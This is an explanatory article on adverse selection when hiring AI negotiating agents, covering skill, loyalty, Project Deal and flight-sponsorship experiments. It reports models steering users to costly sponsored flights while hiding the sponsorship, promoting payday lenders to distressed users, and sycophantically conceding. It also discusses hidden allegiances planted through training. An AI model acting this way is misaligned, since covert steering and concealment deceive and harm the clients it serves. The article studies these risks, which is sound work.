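# Adverse selection in choosing AI agents: hidden skill and hidden loyalty

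## What a client cannot see when hiring an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Some agents now search, negotiate and pay on behalf of people and firms. Anyone who hires one faces *adverse selection*, a problem economists first worked out for used cars, insurance and job applicants. The seller often knows more about quality than the buyer does, so the buyer may choose a bad agent or find that most of those on offer are bad.

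Suppose a small food company needs a packaging machine and has no purchasing department. The owner signs up with an AI negotiating service, describes the machine, sets a ceiling of $50,000 and leaves the agent to bargain with a dealer. Two days later the agent reports a deal for the right machine at $47,000. The owner has no obvious reason to complain, but she cannot tell whether another agent would have got the same machine for $43,000, and if so, why hers did not. Her agent may bargain badly, or it may bargain well but be run by a firm that earns a commission from this dealer.

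The food company is the *client* (economists say "principal") and the agent is its *delegate*. The dealer is the *counterpart*, and would still be if it sent its own AI.

### What the client is buying

The owner's delegate consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. The *developer* is the firm that trained the model. The *provider* is the company that sells the service, sets the fee and decides which model to run. The owner probably thinks of all this as a single product.

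The firm that provides an agent may not have developed the model it runs on. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic survey of markets with AI agents, distinguishes providers that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from providers that customise other firms' models, such as Decagon and Sierra.

Knowledge about an AI agent is split among its developer, its provider and the client. The developer chose the training data and ran its own tests, but it may never see the prompts that a provider adds to the model. The provider wrote those prompts, holds the records of past negotiations and knows who pays it, but if it bought the model from a developer, it knows the model mostly by observing its behavior. The client sees a sales page, a fee and some results. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics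 in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that users may not even know which third-party products and data their agent depends on, or what that dependence means for them.

Closer monitoring would only partly help. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three obstacles for anyone who delegates to a language-model agent. The agent works from text that the person delegating has not read. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that are very hard to interpret, even with access to them. And it may show no reasoning, or show an explanation composed after the fact. A provider could remove some of this ignorance by handing over its logs, but it could do little to make the parameters easier to interpret.

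The provider of an AI agent may not know how well the agent bargains over packaging machines, or whether the developer's training left the model biased toward some brand. In that case, even a candid provider can't inform the client. This differs from the textbook used-car market, where the dealer knows which cars are bad and keeps quiet.

### Skill and loyalty

*Skill* is how much value a delegate can win in a negotiation when it tries. It includes opening with a sensible offer, keeping the client's ceiling private, noticing when the counterpart is bluffing and knowing when to walk away. Skill is a capacity, so a delegate that could have reached $43,000 has the skill to do so even when it settles for $47,000.

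*Loyalty* is how far the delegate uses that skill for the client rather than for its provider, its developer or anyone else. Software can be disloyal without having motives, for example because a line in its prompt ranks partner dealers first or because training left it with a bias. Stocker and Lehr adopt the term "double agents" for systems that ostensibly serve the user while covertly giving weight to other interests. They call the parties with those interests (model providers, platforms and advertisers) "shadow principals", and worry that they can shape an agent's aims in ways the user cannot detect, while the user believes she alone controls it.

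A client can infer little about an agent's loyalty from its skill, or about its skill from its loyalty. A mediocre bargainer can be completely loyal, and if a superb one works for the dealer, its skill makes things worse for the client.

Shahidi and colleagues add another attribute. They write that people want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents", where "knowledgeable" means acquainted with the client's preferences. An agent's ignorance of those preferences can be a serious problem for someone buying a house, who may care about dozens of features at once. A client buying a machine of fixed specification cares about little more than price and delivery date, and she can write those in the instructions, but the agent's skill and loyalty remain hidden from her.

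### Before, during and after the contract

Most of what matters about an AI agent is settled before a client signs up, including how the developer trained the model, how the provider built the scaffold, and which dealers pay commissions. A *hidden type* is a trait like these that is fixed before the contract and that the seller may know but the buyer cannot see. Adverse selection is a problem of hidden types, so it arises before the contract. It covers both a single unlucky choice and the slow decline of a whole market, as in the *lemons market* of George Akerlof's 1970 paper, where buyers pay only for average quality, so good sellers leave.

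A different problem, *moral hazard*, is hidden behaviour after the two sides have agreed. For example, the provider might switch to a cheaper model mid-month or cut the computing time it spends on each negotiation.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the larger find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner is able to dig, so it would not help an owner who had hired someone unable to dig, which is the adverse-selection problem. With AI, the bonus has to motivate the provider because, as Shahidi and colleagues observe, agents get no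 satisfaction from being paid.

A biased prompt can be a problem of adverse selection or of moral hazard, depending on when the provider adds the bias. If the prompt already favours certain dealers when the client signs, the bias is part of the delegate's type, and a test before signing might catch it. If the provider adds the same sentence a month later, that is moral hazard, and no earlier test could have found it.

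After the contract, the client has her machine and her invoice, but she still mostly cannot tell how skilled or loyal the AI agent was. With most purchases, the buyer can judge the quality of what she bought by this point.

### Why the price reveals so little

Suppose the dealer would have let the machine go for $40,000 sooner than lose the sale, and the food company would have paid up to $50,000. The *surplus* is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, in this case $10,000. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and bargaining decides who gets how much. The buyer's *surplus share* is

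(buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum).

At $47,000 the company keeps $3,000 of the $10,000, or 30%. At $43,000 it would have kept 70%.

The trouble is that the owner knows only two of the three numbers in the formula. She knows her own maximum and she knows the price. The dealer's minimum is a guess, and her view of the delegate depends entirely on it:

| Dealer's true minimum | Surplus | Company's share at $47,000 |
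|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 30% |
| $44,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| $46,500 | $3,500 | 86% |

A client whose AI agent buys a machine from a dealer cannot tell from the invoice whether the agent negotiated well, because the invoice doesn't show the lowest price the dealer would have accepted. The dealer won't reveal that price afterwards, because it has other machines to sell. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), by the IT services company Cognizant, addresses a similar problem in a demonstration of hotel booking by AI agents. The guest has a maximum price and the hotel has a minimum, and neither necessarily wants the other to know its limit. In the demonstration, the buyer sets a mandate and the seller submits a sealed bid to fixed code, which determines whether a deal is possible. This keeps an agent from revealing the limit in conversation, but the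 buyer still doesn't learn the hotel's true minimum, because the hotel can bid well above it.

Even if the dealer confessed, the owner would learn her share but not what a different delegate would have achieved against that dealer that week, because the negotiation took place only once.

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. A *credence good* is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The usual examples are medical treatment and car repairs, where the driver sees that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Delegated bargaining is close to a credence good, although the client can see some failures, such as a price above the ceiling, the wrong machine or a negotiation that collapses. Other quotes for the same machine also narrow the plausible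 range for the lowest price the seller would accept, and a client that buys forty machines a year can compare delegates in a way that a client buying one cannot. But after a single negotiated purchase, the owner of the food company, like the driver, has little way to tell how well the work was done.

Disloyalty is even harder to see than a lack of skill, because both produce the same result. An agent that steers business to a partner and one that gives in too early both come back with $47,000.

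The three classical remedies for hidden types are signals, screening and reputation. A *signal* is something a seller does or shows that a bad type would find harder to imitate, such as a warranty on a used car. In *screening*, the buyer sets a test or offers a choice of contracts, and sellers reveal their types by how they respond. *Reputation* passes the experience of earlier clients on to later ones. When a remedy works, good and bad types behave differently and the buyer can tell them apart, which economists call a *separating* outcome. In a *pooling* outcome, both types behave the same way and the buyer learns nothing. The credence problem weakens reputation most, since the owner of the food company, pleased to be $3,000 under her ceiling, may well leave a glowing review.

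### How far delegates already transact in late 2026

The most visible suppliers are large technology firms and retailers, which mainly offer consumers agents that shop at posted prices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay without seeing the user's card details. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but the wallet is initially available only to US subscribers to the Pro plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users review the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approve it with a check such as Face ID. OpenAI expects people to later hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. For now, OpenAI takes no cut of purchases, so it lacks one obvious reason to steer users.

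The approval step protects users from purchases they did not want. It does much less to prevent overpaying, because the total on the screen doesn't show what another agent would have paid.

Google began rolling out purchases inside its AI search and its Gemini app in Canada on 4 November. A Polish trade report, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), also describes profiles that Walmart announced in October, which require a customer to approve every purchase by default but can let an agent spend up to a cap, such as $50, $100 or $200. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked Meta's Muse agent, and Constantin reports that United Airlines will stop agents from booking tickets. Such blocks make it even harder for a client to judge an agent by its results, because a skilled and loyal agent may return with a worse price if the cheapest seller did not let it in.

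Published figures on how much shopping people delegate to AI agents differ widely because they count different things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier, but that counts people who clicked a link in an AI service. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe does not give the share of visits or revenue that came from AI. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), from the market-research firm EMARKETER, forecasts just under $50 billion in "AI-driven commerce" this year, roughly 3% of US online retail. The firm's forecast for sales that agents complete from end to end is far smaller, at $1.44 billion in 2026, as quoted in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). If the two forecasts use the same base, that is around 0.1% of US online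 retail.

Shoppers' caution is consistent with the small number. Digiday also quotes a survey by the identity-software company Okta, in which 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, and 41% would not. Among early adopters, 62% would allow it.

None of these figures measures bargaining. Cognizant's hotel is a demonstration by a firm with services to sell, and Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded real goods for the company's employees, was an experiment. A client at the end of 2026 therefore has to rely more on theory and experiments than on market records for the harder kind of delegation, in which the agent's skill determines an open price.

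### The order of the client's task

It makes sense for a client to first estimate how much a weak negotiator would cost them, because on a small purchase it may be too little to worry about. The client needs to check loyalty separately, since an agent can pass every test of skill and still work for someone else. The client can then ask whether the market rewards good agents, because a high price or a large customer base is better evidence of quality if it does.

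The client can next consult information that others have already produced: negotiation benchmarks, disclosures about whom else the agent serves, certificates and audits, and the developer's reputation. It has to find out the rest itself, by testing candidates before the real deal and by setting terms that a weak or disloyal provider would refuse. Once the contract is running, the client still has to check that the agent doing the bargaining is the one it chose.

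## Estimating what a weak negotiator costs

A client can estimate what a weak negotiator would cost in a year by multiplying the number of deals the agent will make, the average price, and the share of that price a weak agent loses compared with a strong one. A firm can take the first two from its purchase records, and a household can guess them. The share lost is harder to estimate because no invoice shows it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which stronger and weaker agents bargain over the same goods.

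### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market that the company ran for its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each got a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with one another on Slack, and no human could step in.

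Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods in only one of the four, an all-Opus market where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between Opus and Haiku therefore relies on deals that nobody carried out, although participants did not know until the end which market was real.

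Opus did better on most measures:

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the p-value for the higher chance of selling an item is just above that.

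Anthropic compared the number of deals each participant made in one mixed market with the number the same person made in the other. This cancels out the effect of anything fixed about the person, such as owning things that colleagues want. Participants averaged about 5.4 deals in the real market, so two more is a large difference. The extra deals are hard to value, though, because a deal may be of little use to the participant. For example, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

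The two price effects come from all 782 trades in the four markets. Anthropic compared prices for the same item so that Opus would not look better just because its clients had more expensive things to sell. Opus also did better in a simpler check of the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other, getting $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

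As a share of the $20.05 mean price, a client with the weaker model paid about 12% more when buying and got about 13% less when selling. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades. That may not matter to a client, because finding a keen buyer is worth money too. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. This $5.55 gap is larger but less useful, because the two averages cover different mixes of goods and part of it may have nothing to do with bargaining.

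The 12% should not be applied directly to a firm's purchasing. The participants were volunteers who worked for the developer, and they traded household clutter with colleagues using money supplied by Anthropic. People selling used household items are often unsure what the items are worth, which leaves a lot of room for haggling. Both models came from the same developer, which charges more for the stronger one.

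### What the participants noticed

Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale, and Opus scored only 0.2 points higher (p = 0.378).

Bad deals for Haiku's clients may cancel out in the fairness average. If the two ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, a Haiku client who overpaid and one who sold too cheaply would pull the average in opposite directions. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and they also show little difference.

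Participants then ranked the four bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold in the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the bundle from Opus and 11 preferred the one from Haiku. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, statistical significance at the usual threshold would have required 20 of 28, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus.

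Still, these people saw what each agent had achieved with the same belongings and the same budget, which an ordinary client does not. The owner of the food company sees only one machine at one price, so she is even less likely to notice a weak agent, and her rating would be poor evidence of its skill.

### Why tougher instructions did not help

A client with a weaker model might hope to compensate by telling the agent to bargain aggressively. Some participants in Project Deal gave such instructions, including one who asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify these participants from the interviews, then compared their results with everyone else's.

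Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive sellers' items were not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, which was well within the range of chance.

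The agents did respond to their instructions. An employee named Rowan asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept it up across multiple listings. But an instruction about tone is easier to follow than one about bargaining. An agent told to "negotiate hard" still has to work out how far below the asking price to open, which refusals are bluffs and when to stop, and a weak model makes those judgements badly whatever tone it uses.

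More detailed advice doesn't remove the difference either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 the same expert-written guide to bargaining, which covered ambitious opening offers, gradually smaller concessions and when to walk away. The models then played buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations. When a profitable deal was possible, the best buyer, OpenAI's o3, won 46.3% of the surplus on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. The worst, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 21.0%.

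Even with the advice about concessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded too fast. As a buyer, it gave up about 67% of its remaining room to concede in each round, compared with 47% for o3. Yet it reached agreement less often, in 86.4% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, while o3 did so in 98.0%.

This doesn't show that instructions are useless. Anthropic did not assign the aggressive instructions at random, and it tested whether they helped clients in general, not whether they helped Haiku catch up with Opus. It also notes some tension between its result and that of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects the outcome. But clients should not count on instructions they haven't tested to make up for a weak model.

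### How much the gap varies

*The Automated but Risky Game*, an earlier study of AI agents haggling on behalf of consumers and merchants, suggests a much smaller loss for buyers. According to a summary by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally matched. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

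The two percentages are closer than they look because profit is only part of the price. If a dealer makes $3,000 on a $20,000 sale, losing 14% of the profit costs it $420, or 2.1% of the price. The models are now old, so these figures are more useful as a low estimate than as a description of current agents.

The cost of a skill gap also depends on how much there is to bargain over. Bergemann and colleagues found a 25-point difference between the best and worst buyers. If the dealer's true minimum for the food company's packaging machine is $40,000, the surplus is $10,000 and that difference costs the company about $2,530, or between 5% and 6% of a typical price. If the minimum is $46,500, the surplus is only $3,500 and the same difference costs about $890, or 2% of the price. A firm that buys standard parts from competing suppliers should therefore expect to lose a smaller percentage of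 the price than someone buying a used bike.

The counterpart matters too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one part of the study they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in every combination. The buyer's share of the surplus was:

| Buyer's model | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
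|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

A buyer that upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one. So a client that mostly faces strong counterparts may gain less from a better agent than the average gain across all counterparts.

The stronger model did better in both roles here, but both models come from OpenAI. Across developers, general capability was a poor predictor of bargaining results. When Liang and Xu had flagship models from three developers bargain with one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the surplus as a seller, while GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. A client comparing developers therefore needs bargaining results, such as those from the benchmarks TERMS-Bench and PieArena.

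The loss of value from delay had the strongest influence on the split, ahead of the model and its developer. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value the deal would lose for each side with every extra round of talks. When the buyer lost little by waiting and the seller lost a lot, the buyer won 71% of the surplus, and when they reversed the losses it won 40%. A seller that knows the buyer loses little by waiting has a reason to concede, so this result doesn't prove that a line in the prompt can beat a better model. Outside the experiment, a client can tell its own agent to be patient, but it can't make the counterpart believe that it loses little by waiting.

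### Contracts that are worse than no deal

When agents bargain over a single machine, they only divide the surplus, so the dealer gains what the client loses. A poorly negotiated supply contract can also reduce the surplus. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Ordering too few units loses sales and ordering too many leaves stock unsold, and either mistake leaves less profit for the two sides to share.

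If they agree on the right quantity, the two sides can expect to make about $2,160 between them when demand is high and $960 when it is low, or roughly $1,560 on average. The three flagship models earned 98.9% of the possible profit when each bargained against a copy of itself, while the three weakest earned 91.0%. The weakest models therefore lost around $140 of joint profit per contract, compared with $17 for the flagships, regardless of how the two sides split the rest. The weakest models also finished sooner, in 2.75 rounds rather than 3.25, so a client shouldn't take a quick agreement as a sign of skill.

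Some contracts left one side worse off than if it had walked away. Liang and Xu had told every agent to reject such terms. The flagship models never accepted them when negotiating with copies of themselves, but with the weakest three models, one side or the other accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations. Nearly all of these losing contracts came from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which answer without reasoning step by step first. In 79% of the cases Liang and Xu examined, the buyer had overestimated its revenue and agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in.

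In a simpler example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. The usual price was about $1,000, so the agent could have reported the purchase as a success.

A client can prevent much of this without finding a better negotiator. Ordinary code can block any payment above a set ceiling, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for agents that run on weaker models. The profit check is harder to write when the contract's value depends on uncertain demand, because someone has to forecast it. The check is worthwhile even with strong models if the client makes many deals. When Liang and Xu matched flagship models from different developers, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side. At that rate, a firm that made 5,000 deals would see about ten such contracts.

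### Working out the client's estimate

The annual loss from a weak agent overstates what a client gains by choosing carefully. A client who picks at random may get a strong agent anyway, and one who tests candidates may still choose badly. A better formula is

value of choosing carefully = deals × average price × gap × rise in the chance of hiring the stronger agent,

where the gap is the share of the price that the weaker agent loses.

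Suppose half the agents on offer are weak, and careful selection raises the chance of getting a strong one from 50% to 80%. The last number in the formula is then 0.3. For the gap, the client can try both 2%, the buyers' figure from the Stanford article, and 12%, the buyers' figure from Project Deal. The prices and selection costs below are invented for illustration:

| | Household | Firm |
|---|---|---|
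| Deals a year | 5 | 5,000 |
| Average price | $400 | $2,000 |
| Annual spending | $2,000 | $10 million |
| Loss from a weak agent, 2% gap | $40 | $200,000 |
| Loss from a weak agent, 12% gap | $240 | $1.2 million |
| Value of choosing carefully | $12 to $72 | $60,000 to $360,000 |
| Cost of choosing carefully | $150 (five hours at $30) | $40,000 (staff time and trial runs) |

The household should not spend five hours comparing negotiating agents. Even if the gap is as large as in Project Deal, it would get back less than half of what that time is worth. A spending cap and a quick look at other sellers' prices would help it more. The firm comes out ahead even at the low estimate, and would break even at a gap of about 1.3%.

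One large purchase can change the answer for a household. If one of its five deals is a $15,000 used car, careful selection is worth between $90 and $540 on that deal alone, so the five hours may be worthwhile. Over a firm's 5,000 deals, good and bad luck in separate negotiations tend to cancel out, but an agent's tendency to concede too early does not, because the agent repeats it in every deal.

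The client should also subtract any difference in fees. If the stronger agent costs $10 more per deal, the firm pays an extra $50,000 a year. At a 2% gap, the stronger agent would still save the firm $150,000 after the extra fee, but at a 0.5% gap the fee would cancel out the saving.

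## Treating loyalty as a separate question from skill

The estimates so far assume that a more skilled agent bargains in the client's interest. If it favours the dealer instead, its skill can cost the client money. A client therefore has to assess an agent's loyalty separately from its skill.

### Four kinds of delegate

Suppose the food company now needs a label printer. It would pay up to $5,000 and the dealer would accept $4,000, so the surplus is $1,000. The gains below are invented for illustration:

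| Delegate | Price | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal and skilled | $4,300 | $700 |
| Loyal and weak | $4,600 | $400 |
| Disloyal and weak | $4,650 | $350 |
| Disloyal and skilled | $4,750 | $250 |

Of the four agents, the skilled loyal one is the best for the company and the skilled disloyal one is the worst. A weak agent that favours the dealer does little extra harm, because it would have conceded most of the surplus even if it were loyal. A skilled agent that favours the dealer can work out how much the company is willing to pay and agree to a price just low enough to avoid complaints. In this example, skill is worth $300 to the company if the agent is loyal and costs it $100 if the agent is disloyal.

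The owner rarely knows which kind she is hiring. If q is the probability that the skilled agent is disloyal, her expected gain from hiring it is

700 × (1 − q) + 250 × q = 700 − 450q.

A weak agent that is certainly loyal gives her $400. The two agents have the same expected value when 450q = 300, so the weak agent is the better choice when q is above two thirds. The skilled agent's expected value is $475 at q = 50% and $340 at q = 80%.

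With these numbers, the owner therefore has to be quite suspicious before she gives up skill for loyalty. A smaller skill gap lowers the threshold. If the loyal but weak agent won $550 rather than $400, the owner should prefer it once q passed one third. The threshold rises if she can't be sure the weak agent is loyal either. If both agents are equally likely to be disloyal, the skilled one is the better choice until that probability reaches 75%.

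With the same numbers and q = 50%, an owner who could check whether the skilled agent was loyal would hire it if it was and hire the loyal but weak agent if it wasn't. Her expected gain would be $550, so the check is worth up to $75 on this deal, a gain that even a perfectly accurate test of skill could not give her.

### Why a poor price does not identify the cause

Negotiations involve luck, so suppose each agent's price can vary by $100 in either direction. If the company pays $4,680, the agent could be loyal and weak, disloyal and weak, or disloyal and skilled. It could even be loyal and skilled, if the dealer's minimum was really about $4,540 and the agent won its usual 70% of the surplus.

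The cause matters because weakness and disloyalty have different remedies. An owner who blames weakness will probably switch to a stronger model. If the agent is actually disloyal and its bias carries over to the new model, the upgrade lowers her gain from $350 to $250.

A client with many purchases can compare an agent's results across dealers. A weak agent does badly with every dealer, while one influenced by commissions does worse mainly with the dealers who pay them. Paired loyalty tests apply the same idea by changing only who benefits from the deal and comparing the results.

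Some loyal agents also fail in ways that look like betrayal. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that a seller can infer how much a buyer is willing to pay from the way her agent describes her, even if the agent never discloses a figure. The buyer would see a price close to her ceiling and might conclude that the agent had betrayed her. Page design can also make a loyal agent look disloyal. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate websites, using six models from three developers, and found them highly susceptible to nudges originally designed for people. Extra reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't remove the bias. An agent like this favors whichever seller's website nudges it most effectively, so its failure is one of skill.

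Ordinary measures of ability may also miss disloyalty. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), chatbots told to work advertisements into their answers scored only about 2% lower on certain benchmarks. A client who saw the lower score would have no reason to suspect a sponsor. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its users, the more they trust and depend on it, which leaves them more exposed if it acts against their interests.

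### Where disloyalty comes from

Commissions and advertising are the most obvious source of divided loyalty, since the provider earns more when the agent picks certain sellers. Shahidi and colleagues expect the risk to depend partly on who supplies the agent. They contrast agents that users bring to a marketplace with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the marketplace lends them. A bowling-shoe agent has better access to the marketplace's data, but the marketplace can also use the agent to steer customers. They also think agents may be free and funded entirely by advertising if extra quality soon stops being worth much to users.

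A developer may also gain when an agent favors the developer's own products. The developer may never have asked for this, since training can bias a model toward its maker. Such a bias poses little risk to the food company when an agent helps it buy a label printer, but much more when an agent chooses its next AI service.

Training can create other habits that work against the client. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) notes that developers train models to be polite, and that the models often become sycophantic. An agent with this habit may accept a dealer's "final" offer to keep the conversation pleasant, then tell its client she got a good deal. Whether this is disloyalty or lack of skill depends on whether the agent could have held out. If it bargains hard with an abrupt dealer but softly with a friendly one, it has the skill and is not using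 it for the client.

A developer, or someone who tampers with a model's training, could also deliberately give the model a hidden allegiance. The model would behave well until misbehaving would benefit a particular company or country. An auditor could read a biased prompt, but this allegiance would exist only in the model's numerical parameters. Even when researchers find a bias, they may struggle to tell whether anyone intended it. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), a study of bias about world leaders, calls for new methods to distinguish bias caused by a developer's guardrails from bias caused by training data.

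### Experiments with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, which holds the provider's standing instructions, they suggested that the model favour certain airlines because the site earned a commission on their tickets. The model was free to ignore the suggestion. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

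In the main test, each model had to recommend one of two flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which later reran the experiment with the same prompts, lists the sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and the other at $500 to $700, on comparable schedules. In the original test, 18 of the 23 models still recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models suggested a sponsored flight anyway, and often did not disclose the sponsorship:

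| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger negotiator in Project Deal, suggested sponsors' flights least often, but when it did, it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. Grok did nearly the opposite. So a client can't rank models by a single loyalty score. If she checks only how often an agent picks sponsors, she will miss how little it tells her about the sponsorship.

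Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in the second test. The models steered customers by what they emphasized and what they left out. Models did much the same in a sponsored-book experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where they also hedged about the unsponsored titles. Some older models, such as GPT-3.5, usually left out both the prices and the sponsorship. Most newer ones left out only the sponsorship, which is harder for customers to notice than a missing price because they see the price before they pay.

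The relationship between model size and loyalty varied by family. Larger models favoured the user more than smaller ones did in the Claude and Gemini families, and modestly more in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger models favoured the user less. A client therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make an agent either more or less loyal.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The researchers put these instructions where a provider would put them, so the result is weak evidence of what a client could achieve with her own instructions.

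Maier and colleagues tested what users can do about sponsored recommendations, using ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

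This is an easy precaution for anyone buying at posted prices. It would help the food company less, because a table can't include the price a loyal agent would have negotiated.

The paper also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. The researchers' first estimate of the rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, which would have made the models look almost completely loyal. The estimate was too low because the AI model that classified the answers had used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning and often returned no verdict.

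Some models followed the sponsor even when the product was likely to harm the user. Wu and colleagues asked models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user then described serious money troubles. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%. In the replication, the open-weight models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200.

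### What the sponsor experiments leave open

The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were only following instructions, which is normally good. It adds that nobody has shown ChatGPT or Grok steering real customers this way, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a richer customer may gladly pay more for a better airline.

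The random choice of sponsors partly addresses the second point, because a model's preferred airlines would be sponsors no more often than chance. But the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model might have guessed that wealthy customers would prefer it. Models did recommend it more often to customers who seemed well off, in 64% of trials against 49% for the rest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that, throughout this line of research, a model's choice of product doesn't measure how much a person benefits from it.

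The experiments measure how often a model follows such instructions but, as the blog points out, not how many providers add them. A client needs both numbers to estimate q. Suppose 30% of providers secretly favour a sponsor. If agents complied at the same rates as in the flight test, q would be about 25% for an agent running on Grok 4.1 Fast and 8% for one running on Claude Opus 4.5. Both are well below the two-thirds threshold, so the skilled agent would still be the better choice in the label-printer example.

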